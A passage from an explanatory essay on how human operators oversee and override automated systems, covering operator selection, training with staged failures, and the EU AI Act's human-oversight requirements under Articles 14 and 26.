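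People who answered before seeing the machine's answer made poorer use of its help. When they had only the flashes to judge, their discrimination rose from 0.50 before they saw the machine's answer to 1.20 afterwards, but it would have been far higher if they had simply copied that answer.

A default that favours the machine therefore pulls everyone's results towards the machine's. This is useful if the machine is better than the people, as it was here. If the machine is worse than a skilled operator at a particular job, the default will spread the machine's errors through the whole team.

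The paper's title suggests fitting automation to the individual. The researchers chose students with unusually low or high scores on a questionnaire about controlling their attention, and found signs that those with low scores preferred more automation. But in the second experiment, the same level of automation was better for both groups. This doesn't support matching the level to the person, though with only eight students in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

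The machine's help did not reliably reduce differences in how much evidence students needed before calling something a target. In the first experiment, students with high attention scores needed stronger evidence than the others, but the difference was no longer significant after they saw the machine's answer. In the second experiment, the difference persisted in the final answers.

### Selecting people who can do the task by hand

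An employer can also try to recruit people who will recognise failures. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) first tested how well participants could judge, without automation, whether two aircraft were in conflict from the times they would reach a crossing point. The participants then supervised simulated air traffic control automation that detected and resolved some or all conflicts for them.

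When the automation failed, participants with better manual skill stepped in faster and more accurately. This makes sense, because someone who can see the conflict unaided doesn't need the automation to point it out. But manual skill left a substantial share of the differences between participants unexplained. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that supervising automation may draw on other mental skills, so someone excellent at spotting conflicts may still be poor at monitoring a system that rarely misses one.

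Suppose that manual skill has a correlation of 0.5 with the ability to catch failures. An employer who hired the better half of the applicants on a manual test would then raise the average ability to catch failures by 0.4 standard deviations. The spread in that ability would be only about 8 per cent smaller among the people hired than among all applicants, so most of the differences between operators would remain.

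The result for failures also doesn't show how often skilled people intervene needlessly. At the simulated pasteurisation plant, operators who trusted their own skill more than the automation tended to take over, so a test of manual skill might also select people who override too much. Employers could check for this by including many cases in the test where the automation is right. They would also have to maintain the skill through regular practice, which the ferry researchers fear the deductions will discourage.

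### Training, feedback and staged failures

Training can change how often people override. In Pritchett and Fleming's runs, pilots complied more with collision-avoidance advisories after training. A rule of precedence also aims to make people follow the system more often. The pilots' higher compliance doesn't show that they got better at recognising the rare advisory they should refuse.

To judge better when to override automation, operators need to learn where it goes wrong. The British signallers' questionnaire can't show whether teaching would achieve this. Herrmann suggests that operators can learn by using interventions as experiments. For example, a plant operator who is warned that a pump needs replacing might ignore the warning, with a spare pump ready, to see whether it is right. This could break the habit of always working by hand or always accepting the machine's advice. The proposal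 hasn't been tested in a trial, and it is safe only where a wrong guess would do little harm.

Individual feedback is promising for a similar reason, if it covers both needless and missed overrides. Waymo and Tesla check their remote staff's decisions, but their replies to Senator Markey do not show whether telling staff the results improves their decisions. Fjord1's log would show captains how many interventions there were, but not which ones were right.

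Staged failures would supply the missing evidence. If an employer staged one harmless failure for each operator every working day, each would face 29 in about six weeks, enough for the test NASA uses for its inspectors. Anthropic came closest when it showed each Claude Code tester a single dangerous command, but one command per person wasn't enough to test whether seeing such commands makes people more careful afterwards.

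Real failures suggest that the effect may be short-lived and poorly targeted, as it was when bail judges became stricter after a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

The invented machine shows what staged failures might do to different operators. Suppose the employer plants enough to double the number of failures that the operators see, and they adjust as if all of these were real. By the formula for the best threshold, each operator's threshold falls by about 0.35. If 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident, the effect on real accidents per 100,000 actions is:

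| Operator | Threshold before | Accidents before | Accidents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1 | 48 | 60 |
| Ideal | 1.35 | 43 | 48 |
| Moderate | 2 | 55 | 46 |
| Reluctant | 3 | 84 | 75 |

Staged failures help operators who were too slow to intervene and make the others worse. They also shift everyone's threshold for intervening by the same amount, so the differences between operators remain. An employer could do better by staging failures for everyone to find out who misses them, then using extra ones to train only those operators. However, operators may learn to recognise staged failures and pass the tests without becoming more careful with real ones.

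### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps a judge apply the law. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

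The Act names automation bias, and requires a company to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much. A warning about over-reliance may make someone more willing to object, but it doesn't help them tell a wrong output from a right one. The requirement to explain the system's limits is more likely to help with that, if the explanation is specific enough to identify the cases in which the system tends to fail.

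These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act leaves most AI in trains, aircraft, ships and cars to separate transport laws, so Article 14 would not directly govern a self-steering ferry even if Norway applied it.

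Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers override a system, how many of its errors they catch or how much they differ from one another. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer might try to meet this requirement with a training course and a job description, and never learn that one overseer accepts all of the system's advice while another regularly rejects good advice.

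Employers can also discourage overrides while formally allowing them. If a company deducted pay from staff who rejected a recruitment system's recommendations, staff could still override the system, but they would want stronger reasons before doing so. Regulators could look for this by asking for override rates together with the results of tests that use planted errors.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this would be disproportionate. Separate checks can make up for one person's lapse of attention or unusually high threshold for rejecting a match, but they help much less if the same misleading image fools both people.
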